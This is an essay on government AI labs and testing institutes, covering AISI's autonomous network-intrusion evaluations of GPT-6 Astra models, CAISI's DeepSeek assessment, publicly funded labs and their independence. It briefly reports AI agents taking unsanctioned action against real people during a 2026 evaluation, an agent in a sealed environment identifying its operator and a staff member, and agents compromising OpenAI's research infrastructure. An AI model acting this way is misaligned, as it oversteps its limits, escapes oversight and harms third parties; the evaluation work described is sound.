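AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

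| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Zero Energy is the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers had planted a way into earlier networks but not into this one, so the models had to find one that nobody intended. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its networks before. No model had finished the institute's easier, weakly defended network until April. AISI recorded that Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts.

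Several features of the setup made the task easier than a real attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models had their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect what the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest list of the other limits. Nobody was watching the network and responding to the intrusion. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had planned, although they still had no login details. In effect they began with a foothold, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer weaknesses to find.

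These caveats apply to both the successful models and the one that failed, so they don't explain the difference between them. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test might also pass a harder one.

Companies and private testers already knew much of this. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top danger level in its safety framework. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security-testing company Irregular, reported a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges using real software and hardware, success rose from 14 to 63 percent at the easy level and from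 17 to 39 percent at the hard level, though neither model solved any at the highest level. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating on 17 November, two weeks before the institute published.

AISI therefore confirmed a danger that others had already reported. It added a harder kind of test, with no planted route, and a verdict from an organisation with nothing to sell. An independent verdict is useful even when a company rates its own model as dangerous, since some people will suspect the company of advertising. Outsiders cannot tell whether the institute's private findings influenced OpenAI's rating.

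If the medians are typical, the 23 successful runs together used less than $10,000 worth of AI. The larger expense was the five months that staff and contractors spent designing, building and securing the network. The best models beat it the first time anyone used it, though AISI had expected it to last much longer. Esposito and Zhang described this same loss of usefulness in benchmarks. The institute still plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, and will build a new version that separates breaking in from moving around inside.

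The institute's forecasts have had the same problem. It measures a model's hacking ability by how long human experts would need to do the longest tasks the model can reliably complete on its own. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend too. The published corrections were useful to anyone planning defences, but they also show how little warning even a well-funded public lab can give.

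### Whether anyone acted on the institute's work

The best evidence of influence is political. On 29 November 2026, AISI sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page warning, which the government published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read from it to senior MPs. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the passages dealt with companies' use of AI to build their next models and the possibility, which AISI considers highly uncertain, that AI could eventually do this with no human involvement.

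Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He also wants an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards for governments to discuss.

It is unclear how much of this would have happened without AISI's letter. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before AISI wrote it. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI had probably helped with, had just made the danger concrete. Liam Byrne, who chairs the parliamentary committee on business and technology, believes the committee's report two weeks earlier had already set out many of Burnham's principles. The institute may have changed the prime minister's mind, or given him an authoritative text to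 support something he had already decided to do. Even the second would be useful, because a prime minister can quote a public lab's warning without seeming to repeat a company's case for its own importance.

The effect on companies is less clear. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier security work and extra checks on users seeking broader access. Thesis9 notes that this followed the institute's tests, but OpenAI had been strengthening its protections since before GPT-6 Astra's release. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has publicly attributed any safeguard solely to the November tests. The National Cyber Security Centre, a government body that had reviewed Zero Energy's design, did use the results immediately to urge organisations to reassess their defences.

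The institute's own testing has done some harm. During a cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026, AI agents took what AISI described as sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This was the British incident that Anthropic also investigated. A milder warning had come in April, when an agent that AISI had confined to a sealed environment worked out which organisation was running it and inferred a staff member's identity. After the summer incident, the institute tightened its security and published what it had changed and what remained to be done. The configuration error in Zero Energy followed a month later. It was much less serious because the models had no internet access, but it was a second setup failure in a few months. Testing for dangerous capabilities is itself risky, and a government that expands it quickly takes on some of the same risks as the companies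 it examines.

### The American centre and DeepSeek

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) started as the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024 it worked with its British counterpart, AISI, to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and made it industry's main contact in government for testing and voluntary standards, with more emphasis on national security and on models from rival countries. The change shows how easily an election can redirect such a lab. CAISI's budget at the time was roughly a ninth of AISI's.

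CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, was published on 1 May 2026 and is one of its most detailed published results. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI concluded that it was closer to GPT-5, about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI had committed to a set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

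| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
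| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32%, partly estimated | 46% | 71% |

To turn such scores into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It treated each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fitted all the results and converted ability to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, the method therefore predicts success rates of about 75 percent for Opus 4.6 and 93 percent for GPT-5.5.

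DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests but was far behind it on hacking, so its lag depends heavily on the intended use, which a single average doesn't show. The average weights the five subject areas equally, which is a reasonable choice but not the only one.

The pattern in the table also has more than one possible cause. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known public tests, or their questions may have leaked into its training data, which would explain why it did worse on material it could not have seen. But the mathematics scores are so close to 100 percent that they leave little room for models to differ. GPT-5.5 also led Opus 4.6 by much more on the two non-public tests than on the mathematics and science ones. Harder tests produce larger gaps between models, so some of DeepSeek's apparent decline comes from the difficulty of the tests rather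 than from their being non-public.

CAISI's findings on price were more favourable to DeepSeek. Only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, met CAISI's criteria for a fair comparison. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. The result gives buyers a reason to choose a Chinese model, and publishing it is some evidence of CAISI's independence, since its parent department wants to sell American AI abroad. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI had found that the company's models lagged behind American ones on cost, performance and security, and had presented them as a possible risk to national security.

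Other organisations do similar work. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months, and AISI found that, on hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Those figures cover different models and skills, so they don't contradict CAISI's estimate of eight months. But they suggest that, even without CAISI, buyers would probably have had more than DeepSeek's own claims to rely on. CAISI adds a non-public test of its own, a second estimate and an official name on the result.

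CAISI's official status could influence government purchasing. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists an agreement under which the centre will support evaluations for USAi, a service through which federal agencies use AI models. Such an evaluation could lead an agency to choose or reject a model, which a private tester would have struggled to bring about, but the agreement doesn't guarantee that this will happen. CAISI is still publishing evaluations, including 2026 assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, of the hacking ability of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models.

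### Two labs for what companies leave alone

Britain's new university labs, BOLD and SOFAIR, are the most direct test of the idea that public money should fund research companies neglect, but they are too new to show whether it works. The government opened the competition on 4 March 2026, offering up to £40 million for a single lab, and C2D3 listed the final deadline as 31 March. On 23 June, the government announced two winners and raised the total to as much as £60 million. It had also promised, in *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, time on public computers worth tens of millions of pounds, which could matter as much as the cash.

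UKRI, the national research funder, initially gave each lab about £8 million. It made the remaining £44 million or so conditional on an assessment in autumn 2026, meant to check for early progress and solid plans. Within months of the start, assessors can judge recruitment and planning but hardly the science, because it would take years to show that a new way to train AI works. The assessment does at least let the funder stop before spending the rest of the money, an option that few of the proposals described earlier included.

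Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, chaired the panel that assessed the applications. She is better placed than most academics to know what companies are already trying. But her employer could also gain from the results, or from steering public money away from a promising competitor. This conflict of interest is a general problem, because the people best able to judge what the market neglects tend to work for the companies in question.

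The two programmes only partly fit the aim of funding research the market neglects. BOLD's search for alternatives to backpropagation is a good candidate, because companies have invested heavily in hardware and software built around the existing method. Its work on scientific assistants and robots is less clearly neglected, because large companies are working hard on both. SOFAIR's interest in new architectures is also a good fit. The University of Edinburgh, a SOFAIR partner, describes the programme's purpose as moving beyond the few designs on which most current AI depends. SOFAIR also aims to produce models that run on ordinary computers, but companies already pursue this with small open-weight models.

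So far the labs have mainly created jobs. The University of Oxford said that BOLD would first hire 12 research fellows and 18 doctoral students, and each lab has £2 million set aside for at least ten doctoral students. Training researchers benefits the public, and firms do too little of it because trained people can leave. But it counts as an additional benefit of the labs only if these students would otherwise have gone without funding or worked on more conventional AI.

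### Apertus, a model with nothing hidden

Switzerland has gone further than Britain and trained a large language model. Two public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built the model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, roughly 40 percent of it non-English.

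The developers published an unusual amount. Anyone can download the weights, the training code, instructions for reconstructing the data, and copies of the model from different stages of training. Scientists can therefore study questions that companies' secrecy otherwise prevents them from studying, including the one about memorisation that Dean Ball thought OpenAI might not want to answer. The developers also left out text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, even where older copies were available, and changed the training method to make the model less likely to memorise passages.

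Apertus was much less capable than frontier models. At its release, the larger version roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, then about a year old, on tests of common sense and reading in several languages. It did worse on knowledge, mathematics and programming, partly because its developers had not yet trained it to reason through problems step by step. This matters less for studying how training works than it would for a commercial product, but scientists can't use Apertus to investigate abilities it doesn't have.

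Training the larger Apertus model took about 6.7 × 10^24 operations and 6 million chip-hours. At the cloud list price used earlier for small experiments, that would cost about $75 million, although large customers pay much less and the Swiss used a public supercomputer they already had. The wider Swiss AI Initiative, which produced Apertus, began with a little over 20 million Swiss francs from the federal universities and research institutes, plus computing time. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than about 15 times as much compute. Much of the gap between them and Apertus must therefore come from methods and data, which companies keep to themselves.

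Some of this would have happened without a state. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, was already publishing its OLMo models with their data, code and intermediate stages. Its largest model at the time had 32 billion parameters and focused on English, so the Swiss added size, many more languages and stricter rules about data. These additions are real but fairly narrow, and a philanthropist could have paid for them.

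The evidence about how Apertus is used is weaker than the evidence about the model itself. Swisscom, a telecoms company in which the Swiss government holds a majority, offered it to business customers from the start, and many people have downloaded it, but downloads don't measure how much it is used. The developers also announced plans for specialised versions for law, health, climate and education, which should count as achievements only when people prefer them to the commercial alternatives. A better measure of the model's scientific value would be the number of published experiments that relied on its training records, which other models lack.

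### A state lab that builds on a company's model

Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020 with the city government's backing, is among the most productive state-backed AI labs. It publishes open-weight models under the name Intern, runs a widely used platform for comparing models, and does safety research. In July 2025 it released Intern-S1, a model for scientific work with 241 billion parameters. The lab trained it further on 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them from scientific fields such as chemistry and materials science. A successor with about a trillion parameters followed in February 2026.

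The lab built Intern-S1 from Qwen3, an openly released language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and added its own system for interpreting images. This division of labour was sensible because Alibaba paid for general ability, which it needed for its own products, while the public lab paid for scientific training, which has fewer commercial customers. It also shows that a state lab can contribute a large specialised model without repeating the most expensive stage of training, as long as companies keep releasing good open weights.

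State backing has not put the laboratory ahead of Chinese companies. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and the other Chinese models that Western governments have recently chosen to test, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, also come from companies. If the laboratory was meant to build the country's best general model, it has not succeeded, but its output looks much better if the aim was to provide tools for science and evaluation.

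In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing severe risks. The laboratory then tested Chinese and Western models for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons and deception. It found that none had crossed its "red lines", though many were in a "yellow" zone where it recommended stronger precautions. This work is neglected by the standard used earlier, since companies have little reason to publicly compare the dangers of one another's models.

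The laboratory's cost and influence are hard to judge from outside. It shares staff and projects with universities and companies, so even a complete budget would not show what the state alone had paid for. A Chinese company might not disclose that it had delayed or changed a model because of the laboratory's tests. The publications are good evidence of competent research, but they provide almost no evidence on whether that research made AI in China safer.

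### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy already owns the resources a public science lab would need most, including some of the world's fastest computers, large experimental facilities and decades of data that companies don't have. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the department to combine these resources in the Genesis Mission. The department's 17 national laboratories are to build a shared platform on which scientists can train models on federal data, use AI agents to test hypotheses and eventually direct automated experiments. The department says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

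Some of the mission's work is a strong candidate for public research. An AI company can't buy the results of classified nuclear experiments, and it has little reason to spend years cleaning up old data on materials that may never become a product. But the mission also extends beyond research that companies neglect. Trump's order compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project and presented it as part of a race for technological dominance, and much of the AI would come from companies that sell their own products.

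In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the platform, models and related work, and agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. In February 2026 it named 26 scientific and technical challenges for the mission. These are commitments and plans, and shouldn't be counted alongside completed evaluations or models. The order gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to demonstrate the platform on at least one of the challenges, and a year to deliver the first annual report on results.

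A working demonstration would prove that the platform runs, but not that it enables research that wouldn't have happened otherwise. To show that, the department would need to compare similar projects with and without the platform, for example by giving early access to research groups chosen at random from suitable applicants. Without such a comparison, almost any discovery at a national laboratory in the next ten years could be counted as a success for the mission, including those the laboratory's scientists would have made with a commercial model and the computers they already had.

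## Can a government lab hire, keep pace and stay independent?

A government lab must recruit from the same pool as some of the richest companies in the world, and it answers to politicians who may change their minds or lose office. Some of these problems mainly affect a lab that competes with companies, but others are just as serious for a lab that does research the market neglects.

### Pay, and what researchers want besides pay

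The US government caps pay for the great majority of its employees at a little under $200,000 a year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive twice that, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. This implies roughly $400,000 for a new PhD and $1 million for a senior researcher. At that rate, ten senior researchers would use up the $10 million annual budget of CAISI, the American testing centre. Some top researchers also own shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for a government to employ them.

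The Federation replies that many senior researchers in industry have to follow a company's agenda and can publish little. It reports that many leading ones have been looking for university posts despite drastically lower salaries. It gives no numbers, but Britain's institute has 100 or more technical staff, which shows that a government can hire on a useful scale. A gap-filling lab also needs different people from a racing project like Leicht's, which had to hire researchers who already knew the companies' unpublished methods. Independent testing takes a lot of skill but doesn't require knowledge of those methods.

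Researchers weigh the freedom to publish alongside salary when choosing a job, so a lab that does mostly classified work, or whose minister blocks its reports, will find it harder to hire.

### Vanderbilt against Lockwood

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Pascal proposed that the US government build and run its own data centres, cloud services and models. They expected a "more affordable mission-driven staff" to build AI for public uses and judge companies' products more accurately, so the government would waste less money on bad contracts.

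Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI industry, calls the idea of affordable AI experts "patently absurd" in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He argues that higher salaries alone wouldn't solve the hiring problem, because ambitious people also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. In his view, government moves by consensus and offers little recourse when one bad employee spoils a team. This is one person's experience, and he had joined the industry he defends. He also says he is an expert in neither AI nor policy. But the national supercomputing centres he knows are among the closest existing models for a public AI lab.

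Much of the dispute is about contractors. Sitaraman and Pascal think the government loses knowledge when it outsources work. Lockwood objects that they generalise from defence procurement and overlook the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, whose contractors have run large scientific computers for decades. On that evidence, a government can use contractors and still keep its expertise if they run a lasting public institution rather than deliver one product and leave.

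They also disagree about whether the government needs its own frontier models for safety research. Sitaraman and Pascal say it does, while Lockwood says that building them is not "tractable" and that the government should work with companies. Lockwood is mostly right, since most safety work needs only access to existing models. Later events have weakened two of his other points. He asked when a major technology firm had ever withheld something critical from the government over a political difference, and in 2026 Anthropic refused the Department of Defense some uses of its models. He also thought companies' training facilities were at least as secure as classified data centres, but OpenAI has since found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

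Sitaraman and Pascal answer doubts about government competence by citing the success of the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Lockwood replies that the government has been a great innovator when there was no commercial interest, as with the moon landing, whereas AI is profitable. Warp Speed is an exception, because vaccines have paying customers. But companies developed those vaccines with public money and advance orders, so Warp Speed is a better precedent for buying research than for running a lab.

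Lockwood's rule is very close to the thesis that a state should do only what companies neglect. In later notes, Lockwood names trustworthiness, safety, security and AI for science as areas where the government has a unique interest. Lockwood, one of the harshest critics of public AI, therefore accepts much of the work that a gap-filling lab would do, though not necessarily the need for a new institution.

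He advises planning for staff to leave. He would copy the fellowships attached to the Department of Energy's big supercomputers, whose fellows regularly move to industry, and add sabbaticals and joint appointments. Turnover is less harmful to a gap-filling lab than to most employers, because people who leave take its safety methods with them to the companies. Turnover is more of a problem in testing, because a tester who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason not to antagonize the company. A rule against such moves would make hiring harder.

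### Obsolete before it opens?

In 2026 the journalist Ezra Klein proposed that the government develop a "public option" AI model to compete with private ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts in *The government has no business in AI* that such a model would be "obsolete before it was finished". It points to Healthcare.gov, the health insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013 after years of preparation. It also expects politics to raise costs, because powerful legislators would fight over where to build the data centre and later governments might insist on union labour or American-made equipment.

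These are good reasons not to build a public rival to ChatGPT. Wallsten (2026) also warns in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that large shared facilities lead to political battles over location, funding and control. A testing site with a few hundred chips gives legislators much less to fight over. The Competitive Enterprise Institute also concedes that government is fairly good at collecting and distributing data, which is a large part of what a testing lab does. US government researchers already crash-test cars, publish the results and set safety standards, but they have more time than an AI lab would because car models don't change every few months.

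The Federation of American Scientists found that setting up an FFRDC, a lab that a contractor runs for a government agency, takes roughly 12 to 18 months from the first notice to full operation. The agency has to publish at least three notices over 90 days, clear its plan with a White House office and choose an operator. The process took 17 months, from April 2013 to September 2014, for a cybersecurity centre that the Department of Commerce sponsors.

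AI can change a great deal in that time. Britain's institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows about sixfold in 12 months and fourteenfold in 18, so the tests a lab's founders planned would probably be too easy by the time it opened. A lab with a broader mission, such as testing whatever is newest, would still be useful. It could also start as a small team in an existing agency, as Britain's institute did.

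Adam Thierer makes a more general objection in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that in markets, firms try many ideas and competition shows which ones work. If the state owned AI companies, officials would decide which firms and technical solutions to support. Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as state shareholdings and profit-sharing. He would rather address AI's problems through broad taxes or general rules.

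A lab that does only neglected work leaves this process intact, because companies carry on as before. Markets also provide little information about the value of work that nobody will buy. But Thierer's point is a problem for research on alternatives to scaling, where a director has to choose among unproven ideas and there are no competitors whose results would expose a bad choice. Supporting several teams with different approaches would restore some of the competition.

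### What happened to the American institute

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI less than two years after it was created. Wallsten describes this as a complete change from safety to deregulation, and notes that the Commerce Secretary had called the old mission "censorship". That overstates the change, since CAISI continued to test models for dangerous abilities. But more changes followed in 2026.

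In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department chose Chris Fall instead before Burns had finished onboarding. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that Burns held the job for four days and that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. Fall resigned in July after about three months. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the director of NIST, the centre's parent agency, would take over as acting head.

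The Burns episode is likely to make hiring harder. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and they now know that they can lose a government job because of that work.

In June the administration also reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI did publish some assessments of Chinese models in 2026, so the order may have covered only certain models or taken effect gradually. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials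 said that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Some critics quoted in the story fear that the centre will now alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A centre with the president's attention might get a dangerous release delayed when a published report might not, but if it kept quiet about the next dangerous model, nobody outside would know.

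Sitaraman and Pascal had expected political appointees, Congress and the press to hold public AI developers accountable, but in this case outside scrutiny exposed secrecy and did not end it. Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped, and three months later the centre was still silent. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. The White House then declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

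A new government can therefore change a lab's name, mission, leadership and publications without closing it. Labs with a safety mission are especially exposed because their findings can embarrass an industry that ministers want to promote. But a democratic government has a right to change its priorities, and a lab that no elected official can influence is also a problem. Wallsten criticizes the RAND Corporation, a think tank, for shaping American nuclear strategy with little democratic oversight. A reasonable compromise is to let elected officials set the lab's broad aims and budget but give them no power over its findings.

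### Pressure from companies and from the state's own investments

Companies can put pressure on a lab by withholding access to their models. Wallsten argues that organisations which depend on the goodwill of those they study tend to drift towards consensus. His example is the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely fund. It has built a useful database of AI incidents, but he thinks it mostly produces guidance that won't make its funders uncomfortable. The institute Wallsten proposes would avoid this pressure by studying incentives and institutions, which doesn't require access to companies' models. A testing lab can't work without that access, so it needs a legal right to it.

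There is little sign so far that companies have captured the government testers. Britain's institute has published unwelcome findings about OpenAI's models, even though its arrangements with companies are voluntary. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The request may be sincere, though a company might also prefer a friendly tester to a strict regulator.

The government can also have a financial interest in the results. Thierer cites reports that senior Trump administration officials held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or part of their profits. If a deal followed, government testers would be judging products that earned money for their own employer, and foreign buyers would have reason to doubt the results. The government could reduce this conflict by putting the shares under a separate body with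 no say over the tests or their publication, but it would still gain from good results.

### Drifting away from neglected work

Even a well-funded, independent lab can gradually move to the wrong work. Wallsten thinks institutions tend to do what they can measure and report, and cites national AI safety institutes, which test models "because testing is measurable". This is a mild problem for a lab that mainly tests models, but a worse one for a lab that also studies new kinds of AI, because that research may produce nothing to report for years while the testers have new results every month.

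Ministers may also prefer projects that bring prestige or military advantage. Companies neglect the lab's research partly because its benefits are spread thinly over many people, and this also makes it easier for ministers to cut. Most of those people will never hear of the research, so few voters will complain if it stops. A weapons project or a national chatbot has more obvious supporters.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a lab has drifted from its charter. Britain's AI Safety Institute still funds alignment research and has received a large budget increase since it was renamed the AI Security Institute. Wallsten treats the renaming as a narrowing of scope, similar to what happened in the United States, but the new name was a poor guide to the institute's work. Better evidence would be published figures on how much of a lab's staff time and compute goes to each goal in its charter.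 If the share for neglected research fell from half to a tenth, Parliament or Congress could at least ask why.

### Safeguards, and how well they work

Having a contractor run the lab is the safeguard with the longest record. The US Departments of Energy and Defense have relied on more than two dozen contractor-run FFRDCs. These labs can pay more than the civil service and can protect their staff from some political shocks. Lockwood recalls that his employer, a contractor, kept paying him when Congress failed to pass a budget. But a sponsor that dislikes a lab's mission can still withhold funding. The sponsor also needs enough expertise to judge the lab's work. The Federation of American Scientists expected CAISI to provide that expertise for its proposed National AI Laboratory, but CAISI has since lost two directors and other staff.

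Experts whom the Institute for Defense Analyses consulted recommended that a sponsor set only "the what" and let the lab decide "the how". NASA, for example, decided to send a new rover to Mars and gave its Jet Propulsion Laboratory the job of building and operating it. The Department of Energy, by contrast, increased its oversight of its labs after concerns about how it managed them, which led to complaints about micromanagement and lost flexibility. The evidence is expert opinion and a few cases, but the principle suits AI well. A minister can ask whether new models help people make biological weapons, but shouldn't choose the test questions or the publication date.

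A law can make a lab harder to abolish. Ministers can't dissolve Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in its first ten years under the act that created it. In the United States, a House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to advance a bill that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, twice the centre's current budget. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient, but withdrew one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

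The vote shows that both parties want the centre to exist, but not how much they will pay for it. Legal status alone wouldn't have prevented the events of 2026, when the centre kept its budget but lost its directors and stopped publishing. A legal duty to publish, with exceptions for dangerous details, would address this more directly, as would protecting the director from dismissal. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. A testing lab with the same arrangement would be much harder to silence, but it would have weaker ties to the officials who have to act on its warnings.

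An endowment offers more protection, because a lab that funds itself from its own capital doesn't need a new budget every year. Wallsten wants his institute to have an irrevocable endowment, its own board and a location far from any capital city. Meta set up a $280 million irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about users' posts. But money alone isn't enough to protect a lab. The University of Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though, by Wallsten's account, it had not run out of funding.

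Endowments are practical only for fairly small labs. If a lab can safely spend 4 percent of its endowment each year, Wallsten's institute of 14 scholars, at $12 million a year, would need an endowment of $300 million. The enlarged American testing centre, at $67 million to $155 million a year, would need $1.7 billion to $3.9 billion. Its costs might also rise faster than its investments if models became more expensive to test.

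Another option is to hire programme managers for fixed terms, usually three to five years, as the American defence research agency DARPA does. This attracts people who don't want a career in government, and it limits how long anyone can defend a failing project. DARPA's successes, including the forerunner of the internet, are encouraging but don't show how much the fixed terms contributed. Fixed terms suit a search for new kinds of AI better than a testing service, which needs people who remember how they ran last year's tests.

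All these protections make a lab harder to close, even when it should be closed. Wallsten observes that new government agencies are politically fragile, but those that last are nearly impossible to reform or shut down. In theory, FFRDCs avoid this problem because each agreement lasts at most five years before the sponsor must decide whether to renew it. But the Federation of American Scientists reports concerns that agencies have not been open enough about renewals or looked hard enough at alternatives.

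Wallsten would give the review to outsiders who have no stake in the institute's survival or in being hired for the next review. If the institute's research hadn't demonstrably informed a single policy, regulation or corporate decision after five years, the founders should redesign it or give up. That test is too easy for a lab costing $100 million a year and too harsh for one looking for a new way to build AI. A gap-filling lab should also have to show that nobody else would now do its work. Setting the review date in advance would make it harder for a minister to use a review to punish the lab for an unwelcome report.

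## Would grants, prizes or duties on companies work better?

Instead of employing researchers itself, a government can pay universities or independent teams, lend them computers, promise money for a result, or require companies to do the research. These options avoid the civil service pay cap and give a minister who dislikes a finding fewer ways to suppress it, but each lacks something that a state-run lab can offer.

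### Grants that changed course

With a grant, the funder describes a problem, researchers propose ways to tackle it, and the funder pays for the best proposals. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) uses grants for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that runs from mid-2024 to late 2027.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme started from the claim, made on an early version of its web page, that very little research had gone into quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA wanted to show that an AI could, for example, help run a power grid with a mathematical guarantee about the risk of harm. According to Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

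DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) records that in June 2025 ARIA was still looking for a single founding team to lead the machine-learning part of the programme, with a budget of £18 million. By the end of the year ARIA had dropped that part and moved the money into software tools. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says this was because frontier AI had improved faster than expected and countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for physical systems such as energy grids. The programme now builds open-source tools that let AI agents write software and prove it correct. It also pays for eight cybersecurity projects, which ARIA says range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

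ARIA only had to change its plans for money it hadn't yet spent. A lab that had already hired a machine-learning team would have had to retrain or dismiss it. But the head of a lab can move people in the middle of a project, while a funder can easily redirect only its next round of grants. ARIA's first-round projects on physical systems are continuing to their scheduled end. ARIA also reviews applications to its current open call every quarter and may make no awards, whereas a lab has to pay salaries even when it has no good ideas to pursue.

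The new direction is less clearly neglected than the old one. Ammann wants the applications to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once they mature, and allows teams to keep parts of them proprietary. Many companies already pay for secure software. The case for publicly funding the tools is stronger, because they are open source by default and anyone who verifies software can use them. But somebody will have to maintain them after 2027, and Ammann lists this among the programme's open questions. Britain's new university labs, BOLD and SOFAIR, could face the same problem when their grants end.

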